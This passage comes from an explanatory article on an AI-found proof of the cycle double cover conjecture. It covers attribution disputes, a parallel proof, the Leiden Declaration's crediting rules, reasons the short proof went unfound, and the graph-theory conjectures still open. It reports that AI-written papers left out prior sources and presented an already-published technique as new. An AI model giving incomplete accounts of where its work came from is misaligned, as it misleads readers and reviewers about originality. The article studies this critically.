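OpenAI's introduction already cites partial results that the proof never uses, on planar graphs and on graphs without a Petersen subdivision. The 1983 theorem is closer to the proof than either of these, and mentioning it would have taken only one sentence.

### What the model had read

Bloom's guess that the model had been exposed to the earlier work is plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol searched heavily when Jenne and colleagues allowed it to, and the 1983 theorem is easy to find. In 2007, mdevos described it on Open Problem Garden's page about the conjecture and noted that it follows from the eight-flow theorem. The theorem could also have reached the model through its training data, without any search.

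Only the unpublished logs could help to show whether the theorem influenced the proof. The prompt suggested flows, so the agents had a reason to try them even without the 1983 paper. The reference list is poor evidence either way, because OpenAI used Codex to write the paper after the agents had found the proof, and Codex may have left out a source the agents used.

The case for citing the paper doesn't depend on whether the model had read it. If a human mathematician rediscovered a 43-year-old strategy, a referee who recognized it would still ask for a reference. What the model had read matters more for judging how original its work was.

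### Kintali's paper

In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Shiva Kintali completed a proof with nearly the same argument. Kintali describes writing a high-level strategy in four stages and asking Codex to apply it to open problems related to the conjecture. Codex listed eight. Over many rounds, Kintali supplied ideas from graph theory and had Codex work through examples, fill gaps, fix errors and check the proof section by section.

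Kintali lists several differences between the new proof and OpenAI's, chiefly that the new proof uses elimination instead of dual spaces and Seymour's 6-flow theorem instead of the eight-flow theorem. Kintali calls OpenAI's proof linear-algebraic and the new one "graph-theoretic and combinatorial in nature", but acknowledges that both take the same general route from flows to labels.

These differences are mostly in presentation and in which older theorems the proofs start from. Both papers solve the same equations with the parity identity and the same count of edges. They even share arbitrary choices, giving the edge b a special offset at every vertex and using the letters t, g, d, ε and λ for the same quantities. Geelen, Oum, and Hušek and Šámal all chose more symmetric versions.

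OpenAI also used Codex to write its paper, which may explain some of the resemblance. Kintali cites OpenAI's paper, so it was available before Kintali's final version. The acknowledgements don't give dates for the individual steps, so they don't show how much of the argument Kintali and Codex had before OpenAI's announcement.

Kintali's references also omit the 1983 paper, but they include two works by Zhang, alone or with a co-author, on getting double covers from flows. Kintali is the sole author and thanks nobody else, but describes Codex's part in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's paper names no human author and credits the entire proof to the model.

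### OpenAI's response and a similar complaint

OpenAI is not known to have replied to Bloom or to have added the 1983 paper to its references.

The problem came up again with the ten results that OpenAI released in August. Steve Miller (2026) of Yeshiva University, in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, examined the first, an improvement on the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, which limits how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Miller was deeply impressed by the result. In its account of how the model found it, OpenAI presented the use of a Mellin transform as the first new idea, but Miller found the same technique in a ten-year-old paper that OpenAI had not cited. That paper was the first hit in a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

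This complaint is more serious than Bloom's because it concerns a specific technique that OpenAI presented as new. Miller suggested that either OpenAI was careless or the model had learned the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer identify the source of an idea. The release gave no contact address, and Miller had received no response by 16 August.

Human mathematicians had supplied the missing history for an earlier OpenAI result. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, nine mathematicians, including Bloom, wrote a shorter version of the proof with comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, attributes crucial ideas to three earlier groups of authors, "at least in retrospect". The cycle double cover proof has no comparable joint paper, although Zhang's note and the article by Hušek and Šámal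 fill in some of its history.

### Rules for crediting AI proofs

The most prominent proposal for such rules is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published on 2 June, five weeks before OpenAI announced the proof. It followed a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names. OpenAI is not obliged to follow its recommendations.

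OpenAI's paper meets some of them and not others:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | Names the models and has a published prompt, but gives no computing cost |
| Provide a formal proof where feasible | Has a Lean formalization |
| Make an active effort to find and credit sources | Cites the flow theorems but not the earlier covers built from flows |
| Say so if proper attribution is impossible | Contains no such statement |
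| Keep credit and responsibility with humans | Credits the model and names no person |
| Publish in a peer-reviewed venue | Appeared on OpenAI's website |

The recommendation about human credit is the most contested. According to *Quick clarification on authorship*, some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The post also quotes OpenAI's August statement, in which the company expressed respect for the signatories and wrote that such questions "cannot be answered by a technology company alone".

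An OpenAI employee could take responsibility for the proof's references, and correct them when someone like Bloom points out a gap, without being credited with the discovery. Naming an employee as the discoverer would be misleading, since the company says that the model found the proof. Hušek and Šámal give a good example of precise credit. They list five of their own observations as reformulations of OpenAI's proof, state which of their results are new, and disclose that they used GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable for drafts.

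## Why a short proof went unfound for decades

The most recent theorem the proof needs is the eight-flow theorem of 1975, and the linear algebra is taught in a first university course. OpenAI takes the reduction to cubic graphs from Jaeger's 1985 survey, the newest source the argument relies on. Thomas Bloom thinks someone could have found the proof in the 1980s, according to The Decoder. Jaeger and others were working on both flows and double covers at the time, so it is odd that nobody did.

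### The obvious labelling

Bloom suspects that the key step involves a small, counterintuitive twist. He imagines a person "trying the natural labelling first", seeing the linear algebra fail and concluding that the problem can't be that easy. The AI instead keeps trying small variations.

Nobody has published a failed attempt of this kind, and Bloom doesn't say which labelling he means. The following is a reconstruction of what such an attempt could have looked like.

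The simplest choice in Geelen and Oum's symmetric version of the construction is to leave out the shifts. The candidate pair at each end of an edge is then the flow values of the other two edges at that vertex. The pairs at the two ends can match on every edge only if the graph is 3-edge-colourable, so this choice fails on every snark. For the flow on the Petersen graph used earlier, the pairs match on only six of the 15 edges, namely the five on the cycle 3-4-9-6-8-3 and the edge 2–7.

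The next step would be to allow a shift at every vertex, which leads to the compatibility equations. These look unpromising at first because their left-hand sides aren't independent. At most one in eight of the possible right-hand sides has a solution, and for the Petersen flow only one in 16 does. Someone who expected a famous problem to be hard could have stopped there, without checking whether the right-hand sides that actually occur are special.

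Using longer strings would have been another false start. Three bits always work, but four already fail for some flows on K₃,₃, even though having more strings seems to give more freedom. Someone who began with the general case could have found such an example and dropped the idea.

These false starts make Bloom's explanation plausible, but it has a difficulty. Anyone who had written down the full system for three bits could have tested it by computer in moments. The Petersen graph needs only 45 bit equations, and by 2012 Brinkmann and colleagues were testing other conjectures on tens of millions of snarks. Every test would have found a solution, which would have been hard to dismiss as luck. So people probably stopped before they reached the full system, or never tried this approach.

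The other half of Bloom's explanation is also untested, since we can't tell without the unpublished logs whether the agents tried many labellings that failed or found the right one early.

### A reputation for difficulty

Andrew Sutherland says in Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The reputation then becomes self-fulfilling, because fewer people look for an easy solution.

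Specialists kept working on the conjecture, so neglect doesn't explain well why the proof went unfound. Zhang worked on it from the 1980s onwards and published books on the subject in 1997 and 2012. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, Fleischner was preparing another volume on Eulerian graphs and told Zhang that the conjecture would be one of its major subjects. Kintali cites a paper on cycle double covers by Ghanbari and Šámal from 2026, the year of the proof.

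Doctoral students also worked on the problem. Myriam Preissmann in Grenoble in 1981 and Uldis Celmins in Waterloo in 1984 each conjectured in their theses that five even subgraphs are always enough. Others hoped for a complete solution, including Souza, who posted a proof in 2012 and withdrew it within five days. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, told Scientific American that the short proof surprised him because the conjecture had received "a considerable amount of attention".

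Sutherland may still be right about mathematicians outside this small field, since nobody knows how many of them considered the problem and decided not to work on it. A reputation for difficulty can also convince the people who do work on a problem that a simple approach can't succeed.

Experts can miss a short proof for decades even while working hard on the problem, as they did with the Gaussian correlation inequality, a statement about the probability that a random point lies in two symmetric regions at once. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that they tried increasingly sophisticated methods and were certain that the problem needed bold new ideas. The statistician Thomas Royen then proved the inequality in a few pages, using classic techniques and no AI. Donald Richards, who had also tried to prove it, said he kicked himself when he saw the proof.

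### Looking in harder places

Much of the work on double covers aimed at results stronger than the conjecture. Oum names the strong embedding conjecture as one motivation for studying the problem. Other researchers wanted covers with few cycles, covers by five even subgraphs, or covers in which the two cycles through each edge run in opposite directions.

The flow method looks much less promising when the goal is five even subgraphs instead of eight. Any nowhere-zero F₂³-flow is enough to get eight. Hušek and Šámal show that getting five requires the flow to meet a parity condition as well, and nobody knows how to find such a flow for every graph. Someone who tried the method while aiming for five would have run into this obstacle and might never have noticed that eight was achievable.

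Snarks may also have been a distraction. They were the only unsolved cases, so mathematicians had good reason to study what distinguishes them from other cubic graphs, and they worked for decades on the properties of a smallest counterexample. The proof uses none of this work and applies the same argument to snarks as to any other cubic graph.

Work on embeddings came closer to the proof than it seemed at the time. Topologists describe a drawing of a graph on a surface by giving the order of the edges around each vertex and a sign for each edge. Hušek and Šámal show that the bits in OpenAI's equations are these signs in another notation, and that the pair labels name the faces on either side of an edge. Researchers on embeddings and researchers on flows therefore each had half of the system already. But several people, including Tutte and Jaeger, knew both subjects, so a division between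 fields can't be the whole explanation.

Misdirected effort is the best supported of the explanations so far, because the published work shows what people worked on. Bloom's account could also be true, since people with harder goals and more elaborate methods would have had less reason to return to a simple labelling that had failed once.

### The unit distance problem

Bloom says that the conjecture and the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model had solved two months earlier, both turned out to be much easier than expected and needed no big new theory. In the unit distance problem, Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs at distance one among n points grows only slightly faster than n. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin refined the model's disproof to give at least n^1.014 such pairs for infinitely many n.

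In the joint paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom lists four things that had to come together for a person to find the counterexample. Applying the same list to the cycle double cover conjecture shows how different the two cases are:

| What a mathematician needed | Unit distance problem | Cycle double cover conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Significant time spent on the problem | Many people tried | Specialists worked on it for decades |
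| Effort in the right direction | Rare, since most people believed Erdős | Common, since most people wanted a proof |
| Belief that the successful approach was worth pursuing | Rare | Apparently rare |
| Knowledge of the necessary theory | Rare, since it came from algebraic number theory | Common among specialists |

Daniel Litt, another contributor to the joint paper, suggests two general reasons why well-known problems with short solutions stay open. People may have settled on the wrong approach or belief, or the solution may need ideas from an unfamiliar area. Both apply to the unit distance problem, but only a wrong approach can explain the delay with the cycle double cover conjecture, which makes it the more puzzling case.

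The unit distance problem is a documented example of what Bloom imagines. Erdős's construction uses a square grid, whose points can be written as a + bi with whole numbers a and b. The natural generalization is to choose a richer number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as the grid in every system, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used increasingly complex number systems.

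Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample himself, using number systems of limited complexity. He had considered letting the complexity grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He thinks AI may have an advantage because it can explore such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it went quickly through a vast number of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This is good evidence for Bloom's account of how the AI works, but it comes from a different model and a different problem.

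Timothy Gowers proposes comparing such proofs by how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct them. If the hint has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hint the expert would have to search through all 2^k possibilities. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which hardly anyone expected to find.

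For the cycle double cover conjecture, the hints might be to start from a three-bit flow, give each edge two strings that add up to its flow value, and leave a free shift at each vertex. An expert could probably do the rest as an exercise. None of these hints is very surprising, and OpenAI's prompt had already told the agents to look for a proof and to consider flows and algebra. The proof is therefore quite easy by Gowers's measure, even though people missed it for decades before the agents found it in an hour.

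### How many other short proofs are there?

One success is weak evidence about how many open problems have easy solutions. If OpenAI had tried ten famous conjectures and solved one, the model might be able to solve about a tenth of such problems. If OpenAI had tried a thousand and solved one, the figure would be closer to a thousandth. Bloom expects that only a small proportion of open problems can be solved with just existing theory, patience and belief, and points out that nobody knows in advance which ones.

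OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts it made at either problem. It found the unit distance result while testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems" of unstated size. It also published how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computing, but those rates measure reliability on a problem already known to be solvable. After the ten results of August 2026, thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown didn't say how many, but added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each.

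A fixed list of problems avoids this kind of selection. OpenAI attempted all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that it solved five. But the mathematicians who set those problems had already solved them, so the list tested the model's ability rather than how many open problems are easy.

The October release is more informative. About one problem in eleven led to a published result, but even that isn't the share of problems with short proofs, because a full solution can be long. The ten August results came with a 249-page manuscript, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. That averages about 25 pages per result, compared with three for the cycle double cover conjecture.

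The later models also solve hard problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists part of the October release, which includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. In May, Gowers had predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. As models improve, an AI solution becomes weaker evidence that people overlooked something simple, but for the cycle double cover conjecture the evidence comes from the proof itself.

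## What the theorem settles in graph theory and what stays open

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved several results by assuming the cycle double cover conjecture. These results are now unconditional. OpenAI's construction also gives more than the conjecture requires, because it uses at most eight even subgraphs, however large the graph is.

### Eight even subgraphs for every graph

In a cubic graph, the eight subgraphs come directly from the pair labels, one for each three-bit string. For other bridgeless graphs, we can use Kintali's ring construction, cover the resulting cubic graph, and shrink the rings again. Shrinking an edge merges its two ends into one vertex, which meets as many edges of a subgraph as the two ends did together, or two fewer if the subgraph contained the shrunken edge. Even subgraphs therefore stay even, and the eight still cover the original graph. A loop can go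 into any two of the eight. Oum states as a theorem that every bridgeless graph has an 8-cycle double cover.

Since the Petersen graph needs five even subgraphs, the smallest number that works for every bridgeless graph is five, six, seven or eight.

### Surfaces and short lists of cycles

Gluing a disc onto each cycle of a double cover of a cubic graph produces a surface with the graph drawn on it, so the theorem implies that every 2-connected cubic graph has a strong embedding. Eight colours are enough to colour the faces so that any two sharing an edge differ, because the two strings on an edge are always different. The proof gives no control over which surface the gluing produces.

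Carmesin states the theorem for all bridgeless graphs in terms of pseudosurfaces. A pseudosurface is formed from closed surfaces by gluing finitely many points together, like the two touching spheres of the bowtie. Every bridgeless graph can be drawn on a pseudosurface so that every face is a disc bounded by a cycle.

Adrian Bondy conjectured that every 2-connected cubic graph with n vertices and no parallel edges, other than K4, has a double cover with at most n/2 cycles. Lai, Yu and Zhang proved in 1994 that every such graph with a double cover has one this small. The 2026 proof shows that these graphs all have double covers, so Bondy's conjecture for cubic graphs is now a theorem.

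The cube has eight vertices, so four cycles must be enough, although its faces give a cover with six. Each of the four pairs of opposite vertices gives one cycle, made of the six edges that touch neither vertex in the pair. Every edge joins vertices from two different pairs, so it lies on the cycles of the other two pairs and is covered exactly twice.

K4 is an exception because the bound would be two, but its smallest double cover has three cycles. Two cycles can cover every edge twice only if each contains every edge, and no cycle in K4 does.

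This bound also restricts the surfaces. If a double cover of a cubic graph with n vertices has c cycles, then vertices minus edges plus faces is n − 3n/2 + c, or c − n/2. With at most n/2 cycles, this is zero or negative, whereas it is 2 for a sphere and 1 for the projective plane. So even a planar cubic graph that meets Bondy's conditions has a strong embedding on a surface more complicated than either. The four cycles of the cube, for example, give zero.

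### Beyond graphs

A matroid is a finite set with a rule for which subsets are dependent, modelled on linear dependence between vectors. Every graph gives a matroid whose elements are the graph's edges and whose minimal dependent sets, called circuits, are its cycles.

In a binary matroid, one can represent the elements by strings of bits so that the circuits are the smallest nonempty sets that add up to zero. An element that lies on no circuit is a coloop, the equivalent of a bridge. In 1989 Jamshy and Tarsi proved that the cycle double cover conjecture is equivalent to a statement about these matroids, which is therefore also a theorem now. Every binary matroid has a double cover by circuits if it has no coloops and no minor called F₇*. (A minor is a smaller matroid obtained by deleting and contracting elements.)

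F₇*, the dual of the matroid of the Fano plane, has seven elements, and its circuits are seven sets of four elements each. It has no double cover by circuits, because covering each element twice means 14 coverings in total, and 14 is not a multiple of four. For the same reason, the seven subgraphs of the 1983 construction can't give a double cover for a snark.

The bound of eight doesn't extend to these matroids. In some of them the "cycles" are the cuts of a graph. Any graph without loops has a double cover with one cut per vertex, consisting of all the edges at that vertex, because every edge has two ends. Linial, Meshulam and Tarsi proved that a graph with n vertices and an edge between every two of them needs at least n cuts when n is at least five. So no fixed number of "cycles" is enough for all the matroids the theorem applies to.

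### How many double covers there are

Before OpenAI's proof, Hušek and Šámal had conjectured that every 2-connected cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2−1) double covers by cycles. Their one-to-one correspondence between named covers and solutions of the compatibility equations turns the problem into one of counting solutions. In July 2026 they used this correspondence to prove the bound for all 3-edge-colourable graphs.

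For these graphs, a two-bit flow is enough, and the equations have a solution if the order of the edges at each vertex follows the colours. The number of solutions comes from comparing equations with unknowns:

- The n shifts have two bits each and the 3n/2 edges have one bit ε each, which makes 7n/2 unknown bits.
- Each edge gives two bit equations, which makes 3n.
- Only one nonzero two-bit string is orthogonal to a given flow value. If one edge has a nonzero test vector, so must all the others in a connected graph. There is therefore exactly one nonzero family of test vectors, and one equation is redundant.

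This leaves 7n/2 − (3n − 1) = n/2 + 1 free bits, so the system has 2^(n/2+1) solutions. Adding the same string to every shift only renames the subgraphs. There are four such strings, so we divide by four to get 2^(n/2−1) different double covers.

The formula gives a bound of two for K4, which has exactly two double covers. The bound is also exact for the other Klee graphs, which are built from K4 by repeatedly replacing a vertex with a triangle.

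Snarks are harder because they need three-bit flows, and Hušek and Šámal's result for them is weaker. It applies to 3-connected cubic graphs whose shortest cycle has at least 16 edges, and says that the number of double covers grows exponentially with n. The argument counts named covers first and then divides by the number of ways to name the same cycles:

1. By an unpublished theorem of DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal, a 3-connected cubic graph has at least 2^(n/2−1) nowhere-zero F₂³-flows.
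2. OpenAI's proof gives at least one solution for each flow. Adding any of the eight strings to all the shifts gives seven more, for a total of at least 2^(n/2+2) named covers.
3. If a cover has c cycles, one can name them in at most 8 × 7 × 6 × 6^(c−3) ways. The three cycles at a starting vertex need different names. Moving along an edge to the next vertex meets at most one new cycle, which must differ from the two cycles on that edge.
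4. The lengths of the cycles add up to 3n, twice the number of edges. If every cycle has at least g edges, there are at most 3n/g of them.

The covers outnumber the namings when n/2 is larger than (3n/g) log₂ 6, so g must be larger than about 15.5. At g = 16, the guaranteed number of covers doubles only about every 65 vertices, while the conjecture predicts doubling every two. Still, the result applies to some snarks, because some of Kochol's snarks have no short cycles.

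Hušek and Šámal also give a version that doesn't rely on the unpublished theorem. The least common of the seven labels appears on at most a seventh of the edges. Adding that label along any even subgraph that avoids those edges never turns an edge into 000. This produces enough flows to prove exponential growth when every cycle has at least 28 edges.

Three bits don't produce every double cover. For example, one cubic graph with 24 vertices has a double cover by nine cycles, every two of which share an edge. The cycles need nine different names, but there are only eight three-bit strings. With log₂ n bits or more, every double cover comes from some flow, but with four or more bits some flows have no solution.

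### A test for planarity

The flows without solutions give a test for planarity. Hušek and Šámal prove that a connected bridgeless cubic graph is planar exactly when the compatibility equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero flow with five bits. If the graph is 3-edge-colourable, it is enough to check the nowhere-zero flows with four bits.

If the graph is planar, the names of the faces solve the equations, as they did for K4. If it isn't, by Kuratowski's theorem it contains a copy of K₃,₃ in which paths may replace edges. (The theorem also allows a copy of K₅, but that needs vertices with four edges.) Hušek and Šámal choose two cycles in the copy that can't both be combinations of the cycles in a single double cover. They then take any nowhere-zero flow and append two bits to each edge's label, one for each chosen cycle, indicating whether the edge lies on it. A solution to the equations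 for these labels would give a double cover whose cycles combine to form each chosen cycle, so no solution exists.

A snark needs three bits for a nowhere-zero flow, and the two extra bits make five, which may be more than necessary. In Hušek and Šámal's experiments, every nonplanar graph they tested had an unsolvable flow with four bits, but they couldn't prove this for all nonplanar graphs.

### The conjectures that remain

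Several well-known conjectures ask for more than a double cover:

| Conjecture | What it asks for | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| 5-cycle double cover | Five even subgraphs that cover every edge twice | Eight are enough |
| Orientable 5-cycle double cover | Five such subgraphs, directed so that the two on each edge run in opposite directions | Eight are enough without directions |
| Tutte's 5-flow conjecture | A nowhere-zero 5-flow on every bridgeless graph | A nowhere-zero 6-flow |
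| Strong embedding | A strong embedding of every 2-connected graph | True for cubic graphs |
| Bondy's general bound | At most n − 1 cycles for a connected bridgeless graph without loops or parallel edges | At most n/2 for 2-connected cubic graphs other than K4 |
| Berge–Fulkerson | Six even subgraphs that cover every edge of a bridgeless cubic graph four times | Seven are enough |

Oum still described all of them as unproved in August 2026, and nobody appears to have solved any of them by early December. OpenAI's October release doesn't seem to contain a proof of any of them. Fortnow's selection from it lists 37 groups of combinatorics papers, and none of their titles mentions one of these conjectures. The selection includes related problems, such as Barnette's conjecture on cycles that visit every vertex of certain planar cubic graphs.

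### From eight subgraphs to five

Hušek and Šámal restate the 5-cycle double cover conjecture as a condition on the flow. If a cubic graph has a double cover by five even subgraphs, we can name them 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, and label each edge with the sum of the names of the two subgraphs that contain it. Only one name begins with a 1, so an edge's label begins with a 1 exactly when the edge is in subgraph 100. The label is 100 exactly when the edge is in both 000 and 100.

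We now delete the edges of subgraph 100 and mark every vertex that touched an edge labelled 100. The remaining part of subgraph 000 has one edge at each marked vertex and an even number at every other vertex. In any graph, each connected piece has an even number of vertices with an odd number of edges. So after the deletion, every connected piece contains an even number of marked vertices.

Hušek and Šámal use the compatibility equations to prove the converse. If a graph has a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow that passes this parity test, then it has a double cover by five even subgraphs. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that every bridgeless cubic graph has such a flow.

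For the Petersen graph, we can name the five cycles from the earlier table in order, so that the nine-edge cycle is 100. The edges labelled 100 are then 1–2 and 5–7. Deleting the nine-edge cycle leaves four pieces:

| Edges of the piece | Marked vertices |
|---|---|
| 0–1, 0–4, 0–5 | 1, 5 |
| 2–7 | 2, 7 |
| 3–8 | none |
| 6–9 | none |

Every piece has an even number of marked vertices, so this flow passes. The flow we used earlier for the Petersen graph fails, because its only edge labelled 100 is 2–7, and vertices 2 and 7 end up in different pieces. Changing coordinates fixes this, since both flows produce the same five cycles under different names.

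The eight-flow theorem gives no information about the parity of the pieces, so it doesn't guarantee a flow that passes.

### A partial result found with the same kind of prompt

Ulyanov (2026) settled one special case in July 2026, proving in *Graph Puzzles III.1* that a cubic graph has a 5-cycle double cover if it has a dominating cycle, meaning a cycle that contains at least one end of every edge. The dominating cycle is one of the five subgraphs in the cover. Ulyanov describes the proof as "essentially due to gpt 5.6 pro", which found it after two rounds with a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of hints. Ulyanov has formalized the main theorem in Lean.

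That theorem is Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture. It concerns Euler tours, which are closed routes that use every edge exactly once, in connected graphs where every vertex has an even number of edges, at least four. According to the conjecture, for any such tour one can split the graph's edges into cycles so that no cycle contains two edges that are consecutive on the tour. Ulyanov proves the stronger result that one can colour the edges with four colours so that consecutive edges on the tour have different colours and each colour occurs an even number of times at every vertex.

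To apply this to a cubic graph with a dominating cycle C, we delete the edges of C. Each remaining piece is either a single edge with both ends on C or a vertex outside C with its three edges. Shrinking each piece to a point turns C into an Euler tour of a graph whose vertices have four or six edges. Ulyanov's theorem then gives a colouring of the edges of C.

Each colour now gives an even subgraph of the original graph. In every piece, either zero or two of the ends on C touch an edge of that colour, and if there are two, we join them by the path through the piece. The four subgraphs cover each edge of C once and every other edge twice. Adding C completes the double cover. The five cycles of the Petersen graph have this form, with the nine-edge cycle as C.

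Ulyanov's proof also uses strings of bits, but its equations are quadratic, so linear algebra isn't enough. It relies on the Chevalley–Warning theorem, by which a system of polynomial equations between bits has an even number of solutions if the degrees add up to less than the number of unknowns. Some solutions use forbidden zero values. Ulyanov excludes these and finds that an odd number remain, so there is at least one valid solution. The argument doesn't apply to the many cubic graphs that have no dominating cycle.

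### The end of the Petersen colouring conjecture

In 1988 Jaeger conjectured that one can map the edges of any bridgeless cubic graph to edges of the Petersen graph so that the three edges at each vertex go to the three edges at some vertex of that graph. Until the summer of 2026, this conjecture offered a possible way to settle both the 5-cycle and the Berge–Fulkerson conjectures.

Given such a map, we can take a double cover of the Petersen graph by five cycles and, for each cycle, collect the edges that map to it. At every vertex, either none or two of the three edges map to a given cycle, so the collected sets are five even subgraphs that together cover every edge twice.

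Jaeger's conjecture is false. In July, an account on X posted a counterexample with 68 vertices and credited it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture. In August, Putman used an AI model to find two more with 112 vertices. All three were checked only by computer. In *Disproving the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2026) explained why these graphs fail and used the explanation to build two counterexamples with 52 vertices, which come with a proof by hand. Each consists of three 17-vertex pieces around a central vertex. A piece allows only nine kinds of colouring, and no three of these kinds fit together.

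This doesn't refute the 5-cycle conjecture or the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, both of which Jaeger's would have implied. Goedgebeur and colleagues checked by computer that all five of these counterexamples satisfy both. They also tested more than seven billion snarks with 38 vertices, which took about 12 years of processor time, and concluded that the smallest counterexample to Jaeger's conjecture has at least 40 vertices. Every bridgeless cubic graph with fewer than 40 vertices therefore satisfies the other two conjectures. But the best structural reason to believe those two no longer holds, and larger graphs could still violate one or both.

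Another approach uses perfect matchings, sets of edges that meet every vertex exactly once. In 2019 Hakobyan and Mkrtchyan proved that the 5-cycle conjecture is true exactly when four perfect matchings can cover all the edges of every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph. In a claw-free cubic graph without parallel edges, every vertex lies on a triangle. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings*, proved that five perfect matchings can always cover these graphs. They also proved that four can cover at least 299/315 of the edges, or about 95%, but the conjecture requires four to cover all of them.

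### Directed covers and Tutte's 5-flow conjecture

Archdeacon and Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has an orientable 5-cycle double cover, which would imply Tutte's 5-flow conjecture. To get the flow from the cover, we number its subgraphs from 1 to 5 and send i units around subgraph i. An edge in subgraphs i and j then carries i − j units. Since i and j are different, every edge carries between 1 and 4 units in one direction or the other, so the result is a nowhere-zero 5-flow.

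The Petersen graph has such a cover. The same five cycles work if we direct them as follows:

| Units | Directed cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0→1→2→7→5→0 |
| 2 | 0→4→9→6→1→0 |
| 3 | 0→5→8→3→4→0 |
| 4 | 2→3→8→6→9→7→2 |
| 5 | 1→6→8→5→7→9→4→3→2→1 |

At vertex 0, for instance, one unit arrives from vertex 1, one arrives from vertex 4, and two leave for vertex 5.

OpenAI's method doesn't record these directions, because labels in F₂³ are the same whichever way a cycle runs. Even a directed version of the theorem with eight subgraphs would give only a nowhere-zero 8-flow, which Kilpatrick and Jaeger already proved to exist in the 1970s. Improving on Seymour's 6-flow theorem would require five directed subgraphs.

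Recent work on flows still treats Tutte's conjecture as open. *Integer Flows on Cyclic Covers of Graphs* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies "covers" of a graph, which here are larger graphs that look the same as the original around each vertex, not lists of cycles. It shows that copies of any bridgeless graph can be combined into a cover with a nowhere-zero 3-flow if the number of copies is even, or a nowhere-zero 4-flow if the number is odd and at least three. The obstacle to small flows must therefore lie in how the whole graph fits together, not in its structure around each vertex.

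### Vertices with many edges

The strong embedding conjecture and Bondy's general bound are open for a different reason. The proof works with cubic graphs, and shrinking the rings to get back to the original graph loses information.

At a vertex with four or more edges, the discs on the cycles can form separate groups, as they do in the bowtie. If the edges are a, b, c and d, this happens when two cycles pass through a and b and the other two pass through c and d. A strong embedding needs the four discs to form a single ring, for example by joining a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. OpenAI's proof has no step that ensures the chosen cycles meet this condition.

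Bondy's general conjecture says that every connected bridgeless graph with n vertices and no loops or parallel edges has a double cover by at most n − 1 cycles. This bound can't be lowered, because a graph with an edge between every two vertices needs at least n − 1 cycles. Each vertex in such a graph has n − 1 edges, and the cover uses each edge twice. A cycle through the vertex uses two of these edges once each, so n − 1 cycles must pass through it.

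Eight even subgraphs don't give this bound, because each can split into many cycles. A graph with n vertices can have almost n²/2 edges, so splitting its even subgraphs mostly into triangles could produce far more than n cycles.

Another conjecture, by Erdős and Gallai, would give a bound on the number of cycles, though a weaker one than n − 1. It says that for some fixed number C, any graph with n vertices splits into at most Cn cycles and single edges. If the graph is an even subgraph, the single edges form an even set, so they split into cycles too. A double cover by eight even subgraphs would therefore give a double cover by at most 8Cn cycles. OpenAI's October release includes a paper on the Erdős–Gallai conjecture. Its title suggests a proof, since it lacks the word "counterexample", which appears in the titles of several of the release's refutations.

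### Perfect matchings

Under the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain each edge exactly twice. *On some perfect matching conjectures in infinite, cubic, bridgeless graphs* (Magalhães Júnior and Silva, 2026) dates the conjecture to 1971 and shows that it is equivalent to its version for infinite graphs.

If the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture is true, every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together cover each edge exactly twice. Removing any one of these matchings leaves an even subgraph, with two edges at every vertex. Each edge lies in two of the matchings, so it lies in four of the six even subgraphs. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the existence of six even subgraphs that together cover every edge four times. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger proved in 1983 that this can be done with seven.

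OpenAI's theorem doesn't close this gap of one. To cover each of the three edges at a vertex four times, six even subgraphs must pass through that vertex, since each can use only two of the edges. In OpenAI's construction, only three of the eight subgraphs pass through any vertex. The other five miss it, so their complements contain all three of its edges and can't be perfect matchings.

The Fan–Raspaud conjecture, which is weaker than the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, is also open. It states that every bridgeless cubic graph has three perfect matchings with no edge common to all three. *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (2026) explains that any three of the six matchings in the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture have this property, because no edge lies in more than two of the six.

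## How mathematicians and the press received the proof

Graph theorists accepted the proof quickly, and by the end of July some were using it in their own papers. The general press covered it for about ten days, often with mistakes, and then turned to larger AI results.

### What mathematicians said

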